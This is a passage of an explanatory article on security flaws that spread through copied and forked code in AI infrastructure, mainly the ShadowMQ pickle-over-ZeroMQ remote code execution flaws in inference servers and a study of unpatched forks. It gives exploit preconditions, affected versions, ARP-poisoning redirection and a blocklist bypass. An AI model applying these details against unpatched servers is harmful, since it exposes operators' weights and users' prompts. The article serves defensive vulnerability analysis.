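# Security flaws inherited through forked and copied code in AI frameworks

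## How AI code is copied, frozen and fixed

Companies and researchers that build artificial intelligence systems take much of their software from open-source projects, often by copying the code. A copy contains the security flaws the original had when it was copied. If the original project (the upstream) later fixes one of those flaws, the projects that took its code (the downstream) remain vulnerable until someone fixes them too. A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that is publicly known but still unpatched in a particular piece of software.

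Developers commonly copy code. Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Did You Forkget It?* that more than 40% of repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, are forks, meaning they started from another project's code and history.

An AI system stacks several layers of such software. A numerical library such as PyTorch does the arithmetic, usually on graphics processors (GPUs). A training framework such as DeepSpeed or LLaMA-Factory uses that library to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Developers save the weights in model files and publish them, sometimes with code alongside. An inference server such as vLLM or SGLang loads the files and answers requests. Many companies put an LLM gateway such as LiteLLM in front of the server to route requests and hold the access keys, and agent tools connect the model to databases, browsers and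 other programs. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* that this software attracts attackers because it accepts files and settings from outsiders and uses them in privileged operations, such as launching commands. Much of it is also new. Of the 688 public projects they collected, 262 began in 2025 and another 148 in the first three months of 2026.

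### Five ways to reuse code

How a repair travels depends on how the downstream project took the code in the first place.

| Form of reuse | What the downstream project keeps | How an upstream fix arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency | A package name and a range of acceptable versions | Automatically, at the next fresh install, if the fixed version is in the range |
| Pinned version | A package name and one exact version | After an upgrade, when someone changes the version |
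| Vendored copy | Another project's code inside its own repository or package | By hand: a maintainer replaces the copy and issues a new package |
| Fork | The upstream code and history, plus its own changes | By hand: a maintainer merges or rewrites the fix |
| Copied file | A file or function, often without a note of its origin | By hand, if anyone remembers where the file came from |

Even "automatically" needs some care. A server that started last month keeps running last month's code until its operator rebuilds and restarts it.

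How developers bring a fix into a fork affects how easily someone can later check for it. Developers record changes as commits, each with its own identifier. A merge brings upstream commits into the fork with their identifiers intact. A cherry-pick reapplies the same change as a new commit with a new identifier, so a search for the original identifier finds nothing even though the fork has the fix.

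Vendoring is less common than depending on a package, but its effects spread widely because packages depend on one another. Python, the main language of AI development, distributes ready-built packages called wheels, and maintainers often bundle compiled libraries into them so that the wheels install on any Linux machine. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular Python packages, about 2%, bundle such libraries. But 28% of the Python package index is affected once packages that depend on those, directly or indirectly, are counted. A user who keeps every package current may therefore still have to wait for another package's maintainer to rebuild a wheel before getting a fix to a bundled library.

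### Why AI teams freeze versions

AI teams have an unusually strong reason to leave a working installation alone, because its software has to match its hardware. *Demystifying Dependency Bugs in Deep Learning Stack* (2022) reports that each version of TensorFlow, Google's numerical library, works only with certain GPUs and certain versions of CUDA and cuDNN, Nvidia's software layers for its GPUs. Changing one of these can force changes in the rest. Developers get this wrong often enough that *Decide* (2024), a tool for finding compatible combinations, could draw 2,376 pieces of knowledge about version compatibility from the programming forum Stack Overflow.

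Researchers also have reasons to avoid upgrading. Someone comparing two training runs wants them to differ only in the thing under study, and a new library release may slightly alter numerical results. Teams also modify frameworks to support their own model designs, and with each upgrade they have to fit those modifications to the changed code. If a young project renames functions or changes its settings between releases, an upgrade may break products that depend on it.

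Freezing is therefore often a reasonable engineering decision. But upstream projects usually ship security fixes in the same releases as other changes, so a team that avoids the new interface also misses the fixes. The usual solution is a backport, in which a developer takes only the fix and adapts it to the older or altered code. Linux distributions do this routinely. Alexopoulos and colleagues give the example of Debian 9, which stayed on upstream version 1.1.0l of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. By its eleventh Debian revision, the package contained fixes for 25 vulnerabilities found since that version came out.

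### From flaw to deployed fix

A vulnerability begins when a commit introduces a mistake, which may go unnoticed for years while other projects copy the code that contains it. The person who finds it usually tells the maintainers privately, and both sides keep it secret under an embargo while the maintainers prepare a fix. They then disclose the flaw and the fix together. However, some flaws become public before a fix exists, and some maintainers publish the repaired code before they announce what it repairs. An embargo also does little for downstream projects that the upstream maintainers do not know about, since nobody can warn them in advance.

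When the flaw is disclosed, it normally receives a CVE identifier, a public reference made up of the letters CVE, a year and a number. CVE Numbering Authorities, many of which supply the affected software, assign the identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require an authority that publicly discloses an identifier it assigned to publish the matching record within 72 hours.

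Under the rules, products that are vulnerable because they share the same code share a single identifier. If the authority is unsure whether they share the code, it should assign separate identifiers. The record must name at least one affected product, but should list more only as needed to distinguish the flaw from others. This is a sensible way to track flaws, but a user who searches for a little-known fork by name may find nothing, even when the fork contains a flaw that has an identifier.

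Most records also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores of 9.0 or above are "critical", according to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre, lists the same two bands for version 4. The published base score rates the flaw in general and doesn't account for whether a particular copy is on the open internet or on a machine that outsiders can't reach.

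Until recently, staff at the United States' National Vulnerability Database (NVD) tried to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE. NIST (2026), the standards agency that runs the database, reported that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since 15 April 2026, it has added these details only to CVEs that meet its priority criteria. The rest still appear in the database, marked as not scheduled for immediate work, though users can ask for an exception. Other databases or suppliers may provide the details, but a flaw in a minor AI framework now seems more likely to have a CVE number with little other information.

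After a flaw is disclosed, each copy of the code still needs the fix. Projects that use the code as a dependency get the fix by installing the new release. A fork's maintainers have to merge or backport the fix, test it against their own changes and publish a release, which their users then have to install.

### Measuring a copy's exposure

A copy's exposure is the time from public disclosure of the flaw to deployment of the copy's own fix. It has four parts:

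exposure = noticing + porting + releasing + deploying

The noticing stage ends when the copy's maintainers realise that the flaw affects them. The porting stage ends when they have a working fix in their own code, and the releasing stage ends when users can download it. Each operator must then deploy the fix, so two companies running the same fork can differ in their exposure to the flaw.

In an invented example, the maintainers of an upstream inference server disclose a flaw and release a fix on 2 March. On 23 March, 21 days later, the maintainers of a fork learn that they have the same code. Because they have rewritten the surrounding module since forking, the backport takes another 14 days, until 6 April. They hold it for their next scheduled release on 13 April, 7 days later, and a company running the fork installs that release on 11 May, 28 days after that. The company is exposed for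 70 days in total. A company that uses the upstream server directly and upgrades on 9 March is exposed for 7 days.

In this example, the difficult programming accounts for a fifth of the delay. Real proportions will vary, but splitting up the total shows where effort would help. A faster backport wouldn't shorten the 21 days before anyone starts on it, and if the maintainers never notice, the code stays exposed indefinitely.

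Time is measured from disclosure because attackers can then learn roughly where the flaw is from the advisory, and often work out the rest by comparing the code before and after the fix. Dong and colleagues expect automated bug-finding to increase the pressure further, with maintainers of related projects rushing to check their own code before attackers search all the projects at once. The measure excludes any danger before disclosure, such as an attacker noticing a fix in public code before it is announced.

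### Why scanners miss copies

Few teams follow every advisory by hand. They rely on scanners, and the common kind checks a list of the product's components against a database of known vulnerabilities, matching them by package name and version. The scanner reads the list from the project's own declarations or from a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory of components. If the database has a flaw in "examplelib" before version 2.4 and the inventory has examplelib 2.3, the scanner raises an alert. If a team has copied the same code into its product as "ourlib 1.0", the scanner raises no alert because it doesn't compare the code itself.

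Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis*, tested whether four scanners could find a notorious critical flaw in a renamed copy of part of Log4j, a Java logging library. They wrote four inventories for a small application that used the copy, two in each of the main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. In each format, one inventory recorded that the component derived from Log4j and the other did not. Without the record of origin, every scanner missed the flaw. With it, three of the four found the flaw in the SPDX inventory, but none did in the CycloneDX one. The test covers a single Java library, and the researchers take the three successes as a sign of inconsistent support, not as proof that the scanners interpret the origin record correctly.

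Bundled libraries cause the same trouble in Python. Pillow, a popular image-processing package, includes 16 compiled libraries in its wheel, and Larson (2025) reports in *PEP 770* that two common scanning tools, Syft and Grype, detect none of them. Python's package metadata had no place to list these libraries, so PEP 770, since accepted as a Python standard, lets a package carry its own software bill of materials (SBOM). Later that year, in *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?*, Larson counted over 300 projects that did so.

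Scanners that rely on upstream version numbers can also flag software that is already safe, because a backport fixes the code without changing that number. Alexopoulos and colleagues measured this effect for one OpenSSL flaw across 241 Python packages that bundle the library. Judged by upstream version, 179 were vulnerable, but the count fell to 102 when the researchers accounted for where each copy came from. They matched the copies in 166 packages to exact Linux packages by fingerprinting the compiled code, which Python's packaging tools leave unchanged when they rename a library. They treated the other 75 as built directly from upstream code and read the upstream version from the library. Their tool scored almost perfectly in their own comparison with four others, but it also supplied the reference answer for 188 of the 217 files, so the score may overstate its accuracy.

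Databases that track commits instead of version numbers should suit forks better, but they can still miss flaws in a fork's own commits. OSV, a large open database that tracks commits, searches each upstream repository's history and marks every commit between the one that introduced a flaw and the one that fixed it. Commits made later in a fork are not in that history, so a query about one of them will generally report no flaw even if the flaw is there, as Lefeuvre and colleagues explain. They count 2.2 million forks that may be affected by known flaws in upstream projects.

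### Pickle and deserialization

Deserialization flaws recur across the AI stack, partly because AI software so often loads other people's files. Serialization turns an object in a running program into a string of bytes so that it can be saved or sent to another machine, and deserialization rebuilds the object from those bytes. A careful format stores only data, such as numbers, text and the shape of a table, so a bad file should at worst fail to load.

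Pickle, Python's built-in format, is more permissive. A pickle file is in effect a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can include calling a function by name with chosen inputs. This lets pickle store almost anything a Python program creates, but it also lets whoever writes the file pick a function that runs commands on the computer loading it. The loader carries out the instructions as it reads the file, so inspecting the finished object afterwards can't prevent an attack. The safer options are to use a format that holds only data or to restrict the loader to a short list of harmless types.

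PyTorch has long used pickle in its model files, and its loading function, torch.load, can run code hidden in them unless the program restricts what pickle may load. Among vulnerabilities disclosed since January 2024, Dong and colleagues found nine deserialization flaws in the model-loading code of five projects.

Pickled data can also arrive over a network. If a server unpickles any message sent to an open port, everyone who can reach the port can run code of their choosing on that machine (remote code execution). Developers copied one message handler with this flaw into several inference servers.

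## ShadowMQ: one unsafe message handler in several inference servers

In November 2025 Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, reported that six AI projects unpickled messages from network sockets without checking who had sent them. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ and found it in Meta's Llama Stack, vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Serve and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, all of which can act as inference servers. Oligo concluded that the flaw had spread because developers copied code between projects, sometimes line for line. Its evidence of copying is good for SGLang, less good for Modular and weak for the rest.

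### Why inference servers send messages

A large model often doesn't fit in the memory of one GPU, so the server splits it across several. In one common method, tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, computes part of the result and combines it with the other GPUs' results. A separate process usually runs each GPU, while other processes receive requests, convert text into tokens and schedule what to run next. These processes constantly exchange instructions and data, and if the model is spread over several machines, some of that traffic crosses a network.

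ZeroMQ is an open-source library for sending such messages. A program opens a ZeroMQ socket, and the library handles connections and queues. A PUB socket broadcasts to every SUB socket that subscribes to it (XPUB is a variant of PUB), a PULL socket collects messages from many senders, and a ROUTER socket can also reply to each sender. ZeroMQ only moves bytes, so the programs at both ends must convert their objects to bytes and back. ZeroMQ can authenticate senders, but developers have to set that up.

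Python programs use ZeroMQ through the pyzmq package, which includes a convenience function named recv_pyobj(). As Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* explains, the function's two lines receive a message from the socket and pass the bytes straight to pickle, so any code hidden in the message runs before the program can check it.

The pyzmq maintainer told Oligo that the function "shouldn't be used except for trusted sources, just like pickle itself". The maintainer considered using it on an open socket to be Meta's mistake, but the project added a clear warning to its documentation and rewrote its examples to use signed messages.

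### What an attacker needs

An attacker needs to get a message to the socket. A program that listens on the address 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from its own machine. One that listens on 0.0.0.0, or "tcp://*" in ZeroMQ's notation, accepts them through every network interface, although a firewall may block outside connections.

The socket must also accept messages without authentication. An API key on the server's public interface doesn't protect a separate port that accepts internal messages without checking for the key. Finally, the vulnerable code has to be running, which in several of these servers happens only if the operator has turned on an optional feature or spread the model across machines.

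If all of this holds, the attacker needs no account and no help from a user. The malicious code runs with the server's permissions, which normally let it read the model's weights and users' prompts.

### Llama Stack and vLLM

Llama Stack is Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. Its built-in inference code, called Meta Reference, opened a second TCP port for messages between processes and read them with recv_pyobj(). Installations that passed inference to another provider, such as Amazon Bedrock, were not affected. Oligo reported the flaw on 29 September 2024, and Meta fixed it eleven days later in version 0.0.41 by replacing pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data. The identifier CVE-2024-50050 followed on 23 October, according to the copy of the record at GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database.

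The flaw in vLLM works differently. In its older engine, V0, a primary machine broadcasts instructions from an XPUB socket. Each secondary machine connects to it with a SUB socket and unpickles whatever arrives. Because the secondary opens the connection, an attacker can't connect to it and send it a message, and must instead take over the primary or redirect the traffic between the machines. One way to redirect it is ARP cache poisoning, in which the attacker sends false address information over the local network so that the secondary connects to the attacker's computer.

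The vLLM maintainers disclosed this flaw, CVE-2025-30165, on 6 May 2025 and decided not to fix it. OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2026) reproduces their reasons. V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, its replacement V1 was not affected, and a fix would have been "fairly invasive". The flaw affected only people who ran V0 with tensor parallelism across several machines, which the maintainers thought uncommon. They advised anyone using that setup to run it on a secure network.

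Oligo's timeline nonetheless lists the flaw as fixed by the move to V1. But vLLM's developers had presented V1 as a simpler and faster redesign, and it was already the default when they disclosed the flaw. Anyone who switched V0 back on still had the vulnerable code. The Hacker News, a security news site, more accurately reported that the issue was not fixed but that the new default had addressed it.

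The original record listed versions 0.5.2 to 0.8.5.post1, the newest at the time, as affected. GitLab's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) and OSV's 2026 entry both now list 0.10.0 as the fixed version. The release notes for 0.9.2, carried by SourceForge (2025), describe it as the last version with the old V0 engine intact, so the developers began removing V0 in 0.10.0. They finished in a later release. It is unclear whether 0.10.0 removed every vulnerable code path, so the safest assumption is that the flaw remained until V0 was completely removed.

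The flaw could also survive in forks after upstream vLLM removed V0. Amazon maintained its own forks of V0 for its AI chips and stopped supporting them only on 26 February 2026, more than seven months after the last upstream version with V0 intact, according to AWS's *Neuron no longer supports vLLM V0 starting with Neuron 2.28* (2026). The announcement does not mention the flaw, and users of those forks would have been exposed only if the forks kept the vulnerable code and ran it across several machines. Still, a scanner looking for "vllm" below 0.10.0 might not have recognised a fork.

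### SGLang

SGLang is the clearest case of inheritance. Its vulnerable file opens with "Adapted from vLLM", and Oligo found the same unsafe unpickling there. The flaw in SGLang had no CVE of its own when Oligo published its report. SGLang's maintainers had acknowledged Oligo's analysis, but Oligo judged their fixes incomplete.

Researchers later found more sockets of the same kind. In March 2026, CERT/CC disclosed two flaws in SGLang. CVE-2026-3059 is in its code for generating images and other media, and CVE-2026-3060 is in a system that splits work between servers. Both let anyone who could reach a ZeroMQ port send it pickled data. The maintainers fixed them in version 0.5.10, and CERT/CC added that version to its notice in April.

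CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), published on 18 May, covers the next such flaw, CVE-2026-7301, in which the media scheduler unpickled messages from a ROUTER socket. CERT/CC had contacted the project on 2 April but had no reply or patch by publication. It stated that the scheduler listens on every network interface by default. Antiproof, which found the flaw, says the default in the code is 127.0.0.1. However, SGLang's installation guide uses 0.0.0.0 in every serving example, so the scheduler still listens on every interface for anyone who follows the guide.

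In July CERT/CC reported CVE-2026-14890, another unauthenticated ZeroMQ socket, in SGLang's optional backup system for models made up of many "expert" sub-networks. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) lists every version up to 0.5.14 as affected. CERT/CC noted that the maintainers had begun moving the code to msgpack, a compact binary data format, but that SGLang still used pickle for internal messages by default. Operators could turn pickle off by changing the SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC setting.

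Two weeks later CERT/CC published six more flaws, again without patches or a response from the project. One bypassed SafeUnpickler, a safeguard that blocks a list of dangerous functions and allows everything else. The list was incomplete, so an attacker could get a command past it through an endpoint for loading small add-on weights. This flaw does not involve ZeroMQ, but it shows how hard it is to make pickle safe with a blocklist.

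None of these 2026 notices links the new flaws to the file copied from vLLM. The flaws are in other parts of SGLang, so even a perfect repair of the copied file would not have removed them. They look like the same habit repeated within one project. SGLang has since reached version 1.0, but its published list of settings omits the pickle switch, so the list doesn't show the current default.

### TensorRT-LLM, Max Serve and Sarathi-Serve

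TensorRT-LLM is Nvidia's software for running language models on its own GPUs. According to the GCVE record (2025), its flaw, CVE-2025-23254, affected all versions before 0.18.2 and was in the Python executor, the component that runs the model from Python. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025) announced Nvidia's update on 30 April 2025, with two digits of the CVE number swapped, and Nvidia published the identifier the next day. To fix the flaw, Nvidia kept pickle and added HMAC, which checks that a message comes from someone who holds a secret key.

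Nvidia says the attacker needs local access to the server, whereas Oligo describes unauthenticated TCP sockets and remote code execution. They may be describing the same code under different assumptions about the network. Oligo filmed a demonstration against TensorRT-LLM, but its report doesn't describe how the test server was configured.

The Modular flaw affected Max Serve versions before 25.6, and only if the operator had started the server with an option for the experimental "KV-cache agent", according to NVD's *CVE-2025-60455 Detail*. (The KV cache stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new word.) Oligo dates the fix in Modular's code, which replaced pickle with msgpack, to June 2025, but the CVE identifier did not appear until 18 November. For about five months after the fix, anyone who relied on CVE alerts had no notice of the flaw.

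Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft, is the least documented of the six. Oligo gave no identifier for the flaw and described the framework as still vulnerable in November 2025, the latest status on record.

### Four ways to repair it

Meta and Modular both removed pickle from the messages. Meta's version uses Pydantic, a Python library that checks whether incoming data has the expected fields and types. An attacker who can still reach the socket can send false data, and perhaps confuse or crash the server, but cannot name a function for the receiver to call. JSON is easy to read and debug, while msgpack is more compact, which suits a server that exchanges a lot of numbers. With either format, developers have to define how to represent each kind of object they send, which pickle did for them.

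Nvidia's fix, which uses HMAC, requires less rewriting. The sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key, then sends the tag with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the tags differ. As long as this check happens before unpickling, an outsider without the key can't get a pickle loaded. But the receiver still unpickles anything with a valid tag, so an attacker who takes over one process and finds the key can use it to attack the others.

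In the case of the vLLM flaw, HMAC would stop an attacker who redirected traffic to their own computer, because they would not have the key. An attacker who had taken over the primary machine probably would have the key, and could go on to attack the secondary machines. A data-only format would stop both from running code through the message handler.

The vLLM maintainers' choice protected most of their own users with little work. They already had a replacement engine, and a large change to code they were about to delete would have been hard to justify. The choice was less helpful to projects that had copied the old code. When Meta replaced pickle with JSON, other projects with the same message handler could study and adapt the change. Projects that copied V0's handler have no upstream fix to backport, so their maintainers must write one or replace the part of the engine that depends on the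 handler.

SGLang's maintainers were in roughly that position. Their upstream project disclosed the flaw in May 2025 and said in the same advisory that there would be no fix. Six months later, according to Oligo, SGLang's own fixes were still incomplete. Oligo had told the maintainers about the flaw, so the delay came in the stages of the exposure formula after noticing.

### Did the flaw begin at Meta?

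Press reports traced ShadowMQ to a single origin at Meta. The Hacker News called the vulnerability in Meta's Llama Stack the root cause. Underhill (2025), in *ShadowMQ*, wrote that TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang and Max Serve had all reused the same or nearly identical code.

Oligo's report encourages this reading in places. It closes by blaming the whole chain of flaws on one project copying another's code, but its specific claims are more modest. Oligo quotes the header to show that SGLang copied from vLLM. It also states that Modular borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang, but doesn't quote the lines concerned. It doesn't claim that vLLM copied from Meta, and it names no source for the code in TensorRT-LLM or Sarathi-Serve. Oligo identifies the "root cause" as the unsafe combination of ZeroMQ and pickle. The report starts with Llama Stack because Oligo examined it before the other projects.

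The dates make it doubtful that the flaw originated at Meta. Meta introduced Llama Stack in July 2024, the same month that vLLM's developers released version 0.5.2, the earliest version with the flaw. They had very little time to copy the code from a public release of Llama Stack, though both projects could have used an earlier source.

The designs also differ. Llama Stack's vulnerable process read from a socket that anyone with network access could write to, while the vulnerable machine in vLLM makes an outbound connection and listens to a broadcast. If one team had copied the other's handler, it would have had to change much of the surrounding code. vLLM's developers had also used pickle to receive objects elsewhere in their own distributed code. GitLab's *CVE-2024-9052* (2025) records a separate flaw of this kind in the recv_object() function of vLLM 0.6.0.

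Two teams could introduce the same flaw without seeing each other's code, as happened with the fine-tuning frameworks LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift. The pyzmq function had been available for about eight years when Oligo examined Llama Stack, and it does in one call what a developer of a multi-process server wants. Oligo itself notes that documentation rarely warned about such functions and that AI coding tools repeat common examples, whether or not they are safe.

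Commit histories could show whether vLLM inherited the unsafe handler from Meta's code. This would mean finding the commit in each project that first used pickle to load data from a ZeroMQ socket, comparing the dates and surrounding lines, and checking for notes on where the code came from. Neither Oligo nor the two press accounts cites such a commit to link Meta to vLLM. So far, the only documented inheritance is from vLLM to SGLang and, according to Oligo, from both to Modular.

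The flaw's origin affects how to find the remaining instances. If they all came from Llama Stack, a search for Meta's code would find them. If several teams made the mistake independently, that search would miss most of them, and it would be better to search for code that passes network bytes to pickle.

### Disagreements over severity

Each of the four identified flaws has conflicting severity ratings. The ratings come from the CVE records, Oligo and other databases, including vuln.today's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), which collects scores from several organisations, and *CVE-2025-60455* (2025), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The scores below use CVSS version 3, though Oligo does not give a version for its 9.3.

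| Flaw | Lower rating | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack, CVE-2024-50050 | 6.3, in the CVE record | 9.8, from the security company Snyk |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-30165 | 8.0, from GitHub | 8.8, from Red Hat |
| TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-23254 | 8.8, from Nvidia | 9.3, from NVD according to Oligo |
| Max Serve, CVE-2025-60455 | 8.4 (high), at INCIBE | "Critical", from GitHub, without a number |

A CVSS score is calculated from a few judgements, such as where the attacker has to be, what access they need beforehand and how much damage they can do. The 6.3 for Llama Stack is based on the assumption that the attacker already has some privileges and can do only limited damage to the secrecy, integrity and availability of the system. This seems too mild if the socket is open to strangers, because the flaw would let them run any code they like. Oligo attributes the score to Meta, but the change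 history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024) shows that Meta's first entry had no score. The 6.3 was added in a later update together with a standard assessment by CISA, the United States' cybersecurity agency, so CISA may well have supplied the score too.

GitHub scored the vLLM flaw 8.0, assuming an attacker on the same local network with some existing access, which fits the maintainers' description of the attack. Nvidia also assumed local access for its score of 8.8, as OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025) records, but it rated the possible damage as high and allowed for it to spread beyond TensorRT-LLM.

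Orca Security, which found the SGLang flaws disclosed in March 2026, gave two of them a severity score of 9.8 but said the score applies only when the affected feature is active. SGLang operators need to know which features they have enabled to tell whether the score applies to them.

### Counting exposed sockets

Oligo also tried to measure how many servers attackers could reach. It searched the public internet for the banner, the sequence of bytes that starts every ZeroMQ connection over TCP, and found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets. It wrote that some clearly belonged to production inference servers, but did not say how many or how it had identified them.

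A banner shows only that a program at that address uses ZeroMQ. Plenty of software outside AI also uses it, including trading systems and scientific instruments. Even if the program is an inference server, the banner doesn't show its version, whether it unpickles what it receives, or whether it checks for a valid HMAC tag first. To find out, researchers would have to send the server a test message that runs code, which they can't lawfully do without permission.

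The count is a particularly poor measure of exposure to the vLLM flaw. It would include an exposed primary machine, because its XPUB socket listens for connections. But the unpickling happens on the secondary machines, which connect outwards and might not appear in such a search. The "thousands" are ZeroMQ sockets that should probably have been behind a firewall, and the number of exploitable AI servers among them is unknown.

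There is also little sign of attacks. CISA recorded no exploitation of the Llama Stack, TensorRT-LLM and Max Serve flaws when it assessed them. It assessed the Max Serve flaw on 19 November 2025, one day after the CVE came out (GCVE, 2025). It assessed the other two just as soon after their CVEs came out, so its findings can't rule out later attacks.

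## Tracing known flaws through public forks: the Software Heritage study

Oligo found ShadowMQ in six projects, too few to show how often forks keep known flaws. Lefeuvre and colleagues studied this on a much larger scale by searching the public history of open-source software for forks that contain a known flaw and lack its fix. Their study covers open-source software of every kind, but they name no AI framework and give no separate figures for AI projects, so their results can only suggest what to expect from AI forks.

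Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues posted the first version in November 2025 under the title *Chasing One-day Vulnerabilities Across Open Source Forks*. The newest version, dated 7 October 2026, reports essentially the same search, but the team audited 195 possible flaws instead of 65.

### One graph for all public code

Most open-source projects record their history with Git. Each commit links to its parent, the commit before it, and a merge has two or more parents. These commits and links form the commit graph. Git calculates a commit's identifier from its contents, including its parents' identifiers, so two repositories that contain the same commit also share all the history leading up to it.

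The researchers used this to find forks, counting one repository as a fork of another if the two had at least one commit in common. This catches forks that GitHub doesn't list as such, for example when someone downloads a project from GitHub and uploads it to a rival site. It also catches many "social forks", the personal copies that contributors make to prepare a change and then usually abandon. "Hard forks", which are separate products with their own direction, are much rarer.

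Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, stores each commit only once, however many repositories contain it, so searching a project's forks doesn't require reading the same history repeatedly. The archive covers more than 300 million projects and 4 billion commits. A project and all its public forks form one connected graph in the archive, even if they are on different sites.

### How the vulnerable label spreads

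The list of flaws came from OSV, the vulnerability database whose own search covers only upstream repositories. Many OSV entries name the commit that introduced a flaw and the commit that fixed it. The algorithm takes one flaw at a time and works forward through the graph:

1. Label the introducing commit "vulnerable".
2. Go to each of its children, meaning the commits built directly on it in any repository, and give them the same label. Repeat with their children.
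3. On reaching a fixing commit, label it "patched" and pass that label to its descendants instead.
4. Label a merge "patched" if at least one of its parents is patched. If the merge already has the "vulnerable" label from another parent, change it and recheck everything built on the merge.

Some OSV entries name the last affected commit instead of a fix, in which case the vulnerable label stops after that commit.

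In an invented example, an upstream project has five commits, A to E. A fork splits off after C and adds F, G and H.

| Commit | Parents | What the developer did | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Started the upstream project | Not affected |
| B | A | Introduced the flaw | Vulnerable |
| C | B | Made an unrelated change | Vulnerable |
| D | C | Fixed the flaw | Patched |
| E | D | Added a feature | Patched |
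| F | C | Began the fork | Vulnerable |
| G | F | Added a feature to the fork | Vulnerable |
| H | G and D | Merged the upstream fix into the fork | Patched |

A search of the upstream repository alone would find B and C. The algorithm also finds F and G, because C has a child in the fork as well as one upstream. The fork counts as unpatched as long as G is its newest commit. Once its maintainers add H, it counts as patched, because D is one of H's parents.

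The rule for merges can miss a flaw. If the upstream project and the fork have changed the same lines, the developer has to choose which version to keep. A developer who keeps the fork's lines may discard the fix without noticing. The algorithm would still label H patched because D is one of its parents.

Cherry-picks cause the opposite error. If the fork's maintainers cherry-pick D instead of merging it, the new commit's only parent is G, so nothing in the graph connects it to the fix. Git can add a note to the new commit that identifies the original, and the researchers also counted commits with such notes as fixes. But if the developer doesn't ask Git to add the note, the fork keeps its vulnerable label even though it is safe.

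Git's patch ID, a fingerprint of the lines a commit changes, solves part of this problem because a straightforward cherry-pick has the same patch ID as the original commit. The researchers did not yet have patch IDs for the whole archive, so they used them only on the shortlist of forks they audited. A backport rewritten to suit the fork has a different patch ID, so the researchers had to find such backports by reading the code.

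### QEMU and PANDA

QEMU is a program that imitates a computer's hardware, so that one machine can run software built for another. PANDA, a tool for analysing how programs behave while they run, began as a fork of QEMU. Its developers have worked on it separately for over a decade and have rarely taken changes from QEMU.

CVE-2019-13164 is a high-severity flaw in QEMU (score 7.8). OSV treats it as present from QEMU's first commit, e63c3dc, until commit 03d7712 fixed it. A search of QEMU's repository finds the vulnerable commits between those two, including the early ones that PANDA shares, but misses PANDA's own commits, which start at 16321d2. The vulnerability report doesn't mention PANDA, so it doesn't prompt OSV to search PANDA's repository separately.

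The algorithm starts at e63c3dc in the Software Heritage graph, follows the shared history and continues into PANDA at 16321d2. It labels that commit and all later ones in PANDA as vulnerable because the fix, 03d7712, is not in PANDA's history.

A tool can also use the label to warn people whose software includes PANDA. In the first version of the study, Lefeuvre and colleagues describe a prototype that looks up a project's dependencies in the labelled graph. They created a test project that linked to an old commit of PANDA, and the prototype correctly reported the QEMU flaw. They then ran it on 300 of the most popular Go projects and found ten potentially vulnerable dependencies across 21 of them. Some of the ten may be false alarms, since the prototype used the labels without further checks.

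### From 2.2 million forks to nine confirmed flaws

For the full search, the researchers combined a May 2024 copy of the archive with OSV data from November 2024. They then narrowed the results to forks that people probably use and flaws serious enough to report. From the fourth row on, the table counts pairs of one flaw and one fork, so a flaw unpatched in three forks counts three times.

| Stage | Number remaining |
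|---|---|
| Upstream repositories with flaws in OSV | 7,162 repositories |
| Forks with at least one presumed vulnerable commit that is not in the upstream repository | 2.2 million forks |
| Forks with a branch whose newest commit still lacks a fix | 1.76 million forks |
| Forks with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks) and more than 10 forks of their own on GitHub | 30,665 pairs in 1,364 forks |
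| Flaws rated high or critical, on the main branch of a fork active since the start of 2023 | 1,040 pairs |
| Forks that still have every file the fix changed | 586 pairs in 86 forks |
| Flaws with a clearly recorded fix and no matching patch ID in the fork | 195 pairs in 41 forks |
| No equivalent fix found by reading the code | 135 pairs |
| Confirmed by the fork's maintainers | 9 pairs |

"Presumed" here means that the algorithm applied the label and nobody has checked it. Of the 158.9 million commits with the label, 86.3 million exist only in forks.

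Affected forks were very unevenly distributed across upstream repositories. The mean was 432 per repository, but the median was 5, and at least a quarter of the repositories had none. The highest number for a single repository was 156,549, according to the first version of the study. These figures imply that the quarter of repositories with the most affected forks accounts for at least 85% of the total.

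The popularity filter removed more than 99.9% of the unpatched forks. Lefeuvre and colleagues think many of these are inactive or social forks with no real users. The file filter drops a fork if any file changed by the fix is missing. This removes many forks that no longer contain the flawed code, but probably some vulnerable ones too.

Poor records ruled out many more candidates. The 586 pairs involved 347 different flaws, and the researchers left out 143 of these flaws because OSV did not point precisely to the fix. Often it gave a commit for a whole release, which included many other changes, so the researchers couldn't reliably tell whether a fork had the security fix.

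### How accurate the labels were

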